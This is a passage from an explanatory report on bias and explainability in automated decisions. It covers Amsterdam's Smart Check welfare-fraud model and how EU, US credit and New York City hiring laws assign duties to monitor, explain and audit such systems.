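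Reviewers may also adopt a model's bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with recommendations from simulated AI systems that favored one race. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam combined several of these corrections in one of the best-documented attempts to build a fair model. The city wanted to predict which welfare applications deserved investigation, which caseworkers had decided until then. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped its model, Smart Check, would lead to fewer investigations and find more of the applications with real errors.

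Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of the project in 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* confirms that the model was an Explainable Boosting Machine. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

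The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that deciding which cases had deserved investigation was partly subjective. More than half of the training cases were labeled as deserving it, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

The city first tested the model on past applications, without consequences for the applicants. These are its results by nationality:

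| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on every measure except the last, on which it looks biased against Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of needless investigations. On that measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers instead wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an *MIT Technology Review* article republished by the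 Pulitzer Center.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data using the method described for the lender. Among cases that deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. It did the opposite among cases that did not deserve investigation. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups. But the gap in the table's last measure grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. In internal tests, the model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

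### The live pilot

In 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems.

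The model probably flagged too many applications because its cut-off was too low. Lighthouse Reports concludes that this happened because the training data contained far more suspicious cases than real applications do. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been due to chance. For example, if the pilot included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 20% of the women and 16.4% of the men, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but the gap of 3.6 percentage points would be slightly smaller than the margin of error of about 3.8. The project's manager wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and improve the model.

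The model's readability made it easier to scrutinise. The city released several versions, and reporters could invent an applicant and see how the model would score them. Before the pilot, a council of welfare recipients and advocates had persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and drop age, although the council still opposed the project. But the inputs looked reasonable, and reading them did not show how often the model would wrongly flag each group. The city and the reporters measured this by comparing flags with the results of investigations for each group, which they could have done just as well with a black box. The readable curves also did not prevent the bias from returning after the city thought it had removed it.

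Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. He also objected to the model's purpose, and asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A wrong prediction would then lead to an unnecessary offer of help instead of an unnecessary investigation.

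In November 2023, the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed such bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Caseworkers took over again, although the city's own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

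## Who must monitor, explain and answer for automated decisions

Amsterdam compared Smart Check's mistakes across groups and ended the pilot largely by its own choice. Many banks and employers would do less without a legal requirement. EU law, US credit law and a New York City hiring law each require some of the checks described so far, but not the same ones, and none requires a model that people can interpret.

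| Law | Explanation for the person affected | Results measured by group | Who holds most of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Yes, for fully automated decisions | No | Whoever produced the score or decision |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Yes | Partly | Developer, though the user has many of the logs and outcomes |
| US credit law | Yes, the main reasons for a refusal | Indirectly, until July 2026 | Lender |
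| New York City's hiring law | No, only notice that a tool is in use | Yes, every year | Employer, vendor and auditor |

### Developers and deployers in the EU

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company builds a credit model and a bank buys it, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own model is both. Most of the duties discussed here apply only to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for hiring and for assessing a person's credit.

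The provider must examine its data for possible biases and build the system to log events automatically. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online text, also requires the system to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This requirement concerns the output, so a bank could lawfully use a neural network that came with good instructions. Those instructions must state the system's accuracy, but they have to give its performance for particular groups only "when appropriate".

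The Act sets no maximum gap between groups. European standards bodies have drafted a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, to give providers more detailed requirements. Once such a standard is final and the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the parts of the Act it covers. Without one, each provider has to choose its own fairness measure. These measures can conflict, so two providers could disagree about whether the same model is fair.

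The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the bank, as the deployer, to monitor the system and assign people with the right training and authority to oversee it. If the bank has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them. The résumé experiment described earlier showed that people with the authority to overrule a model may not do so.

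Providers must also monitor their systems by collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's lifetime. This data "may be provided by deployers", according to *Article 72*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. In lending, only the bank knows who repaid. If banks shared no data, the company that supplied the software could notice that scores had shifted, but it could not count mistaken refusals.

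Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months of logs would not be enough for the lender in the monitoring example, which needed 15 months to detect a 20-point gap. Banks keep these logs with the other records that financial law requires. Only the general rule applies to employers, although they may need years to learn whether the people they hired were good at the job.

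### The postponement

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the duties mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. When the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared, only a few countries, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of their official contact points.

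The postponement covers the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets out most of the duties. The provider's duty to monitor and the right to an explanation are in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026, but both concern high-risk systems, whose definition does not yet apply. An applicant who invoked the right to an explanation today would probably face the argument that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

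Systems already on the market by the new date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers new copies of an old version, so a company could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. It may even discourage companies from removing a bias when that requires a major redesign, because the redesign would end the exemption.

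The Omnibus also removes the Commission's power to impose a binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

### Recording ethnicity to check for bias

Testing for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity. EU data protection law restricts the use of this data, as it does data on religion, health and sexual orientation. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to all other AI systems, but does not oblige any of the newly permitted organisations to look for bias.

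Under these conditions, the organisation must show that no other data would work, including artificial or anonymised data. It must limit access to the data and may not pass it to anyone else. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period has ended, whichever comes first.

The deletion rule suits a single test better than continuous monitoring. A bank that stopped recording ethnicity after successfully correcting a bias would not notice if the bias later reversed, as it did in Amsterdam. The ban on sharing also makes independent audits harder. Read literally, it would stop a bank from giving an outside auditor its applicants' ethnicity, although the auditor could still write the test for the bank to run.

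### Explaining an automated credit score

People in the EU already have a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU's Court of Justice set out what this right means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, rated her credit too poor. She asked the agency how it reached that result.

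The Court ruled that the agency must explain, concisely and in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, so printing a neural network's 12,301 weights would not suffice. The Court suggested that the agency might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed, and has the same weakness, since it may leave out the input that the agency recorded wrongly.

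The agency could not refuse just by calling its method a trade secret. It had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much the customer could see. A company can therefore show its formula to a regulator or court without revealing it to competitors. However, the ruling sets no technical test of whether an explanation matches the model, and the earlier results on LIME and Shapley values show that this can be hard to establish.

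*Article 86* of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this may limit its practical effect. But the AI Act right also covers decisions that a person makes using a system's output, whereas the GDPR right concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

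Article 86 also places the duty to explain on the deployer, which may have bought the score and know little about it. Dun & Bradstreet, by contrast, had to explain because it had calculated the score. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. A deployer that can only repeat a vendor's summary will struggle to provide such an explanation.

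### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before neural networks were common. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must either state its specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, confirmed in 2022 that a lender must comply even if its model is too complex to understand.

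The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to find the main reasons for a refusal based on a points card. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just got a loan. The main reasons are the factors on which the applicant did worst by comparison. The calculation below uses invented averages and the applicant from the first section, who scored five points on a card where four or more means refusal.

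| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Difference | Average, barely approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| High credit use | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| No savings | 0 | −1.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The main reason is the missed payment under the first comparison and credit use under the second. Both answers are lawful, so even a fully readable model has no single correct explanation.

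The differences from the average for all applicants are also the card's Shapley values, which may be why lenders with complex models find them attractive. The commentary allows any other method that gives substantially similar results, but a neural network has no separate points for each factor to compare those results with. The commentary also lets a lender name a factor without saying how it counted against the applicant. The dollar earner who wanted a loan in euros might be told only "currency of income" and "currency of loan", and not that the problem was the mismatch between them.

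### The end of the federal effects test

Until July 2026, lenders also had a reason to measure their results by group, because Regulation B referred to an "effects test" under which they could be liable for disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* defines disparate impact as liability for practices that are neutral on their face but harm people in a protected group. A lender using the postcode-only network from the earlier example could have broken the rule unintentionally.

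On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule removing the effects test, effective 21 July. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the CFPB reasoned that the statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a protected characteristic and that these words do not refer to a practice's effects. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, but the CFPB adopted it unchanged. The law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, describes the rule as one of several steps by the Trump administration to curb fair-lending supervision and enforcement.

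Deliberate discrimination remains illegal. The rule also changes the provisions on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Federal credit regulation still requires lenders to explain each refusal, but the regulator no longer treats an unintended gap between groups as a violation. Explanations of single decisions are poor at revealing such gaps, so the change removes the more useful of the two checks for bias.

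Lenders still have some legal reasons to look for gaps. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the statute. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers mortgages. States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims, including that its automated lending model had unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants.

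The lender holds nearly all the evidence about its decisions, but it often does not know applicants' ethnicity. For most loans other than mortgages, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about ethnicity unless they are doing so to test their own compliance. Otherwise, they have to guess it from names and addresses.

### New York City's annual bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 requires measured results but no reasons, the opposite of federal credit law. The city has enforced it since 5 July 2023, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. An employer that uses an automated tool to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish the results and notify applicants, as DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* explains.

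The auditor compares the selection rates of men and women, of ethnic groups and of combinations such as Hispanic women, using the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths rule. The city's own rules define the ratio, so it still applies despite the EEOC's decision to rescind the federal guidelines. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone sue the employer for discrimination. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, stresses that the audits cover only disparate impact by race and gender. They leave out age and disability, and they do not compare true positive rates.

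Many tools give scores instead of decisions. The auditor then calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a large gap between the groups' interview rates. Suppose a tool scores 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, and half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio of the two shares is 1.0. If the employer interviews the top 100, and 95 of them are from A, it interviews 11.9% of A and 2.5% of B, a ratio of 0.21.

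The rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the pool contains 50,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, including 500 from each group who applied to one particular employer. That employer selects 20% of A and 10% of B, while the others select 20% of both. The pooled ratio is 0.995, so the audit would almost completely hide that employer's own ratio of 0.5.

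### How many employers complied

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find by early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, with audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

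These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide whether it applies to them. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. An auditor quoted in NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) said that many employers consider themselves exempt because a person still has a say. This also makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the ratios in *Null Compliance* were above 0.8, possibly because employers with worse results had decided they were exempt.

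The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one potential violation. The Comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's summary, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants who do not know a tool screened them have no reason to complain.

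Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. In January 2026, DLA Piper advised employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. More inspections would help find missing audits, but they would not add a pass mark or settle which tools the law covers.

### When a deployer has to explain someone else's model

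Suppose an employer in the EU buys a screening product that runs on another company's language model. The product rejects an applicant, who asks why. The employer knows the cut-off it chose, the vendor knows the instructions its product gave the model, and the developer knows which version of the model was running that day, so none of them can reconstruct the decision alone. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), warn that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, instructions or thresholds that shaped the result.

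IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that most medium-sized companies have record-keeping rules, but many cannot prove that the rules cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. It also argues that a chart of job titles is not evidence of human oversight. A company needs to be able to say who the reviewer is, what should make that person intervene, and what happened when the system went wrong.

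The Omnibus addresses part of the problem. An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants legally becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's developer must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give the employer access for testing, and the authorities can fine it for refusing. But this duty doesn't apply if the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of use could leave the employer with all of a provider's duties and no right to the developer's help under this rule. Another provision requires the two companies to agree on access in writing, but a small employer has little power to negotiate with a large AI company.

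In the US, a lender must give reasons for refusing credit even if it didn't build the model, and in New York an employer must make sure an audit has been done, even if the vendor arranged it. A deployer should therefore secure access to documentation, version records and testing before signing a contract. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend such terms for public bodies, along with the right to change suppliers without losing essential data.

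A readable model would also narrow the gap, because a bank that bought a points card with its full formula could work out the reasons for a refusal without asking the vendor. If the formula were secret, the card would be no better than a secret network. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, goes further than any of the laws above. In *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), it says that systems governments use for important decisions must be interpretable, explainable and auditable.

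### Auditing a badly chosen purpose

Auditors may check a model carefully and still miss that the organisation should not have built it. Ragnedda and Ruiu call one form of this "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and auditors then approve the result. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Their main example is the health-cost model.

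They propose that audits also examine who chose the objective and what the alternatives were, who controls the system, who benefits and who is harmed by its errors, and whether people can contest a decision. The AI Act already covers some of this. Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some companies, including lenders that score individuals, must assess how the systems will affect people's fundamental rights. But the Act only encourages them to involve the people affected, and the Omnibus has postponed this duty too.

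Auditors have no special authority to decide whether a city should search for welfare fraud or for people missing out on benefits. In Amsterdam, that was a question for elected politicians. An auditor can still test whether a target measures what its owner says it does by comparing the scores with a second outcome, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. A law could require this comparison wherever a suitable second outcome exists. The New York audit counts who was selected without checking who could do the job, so it does not use any outcome.
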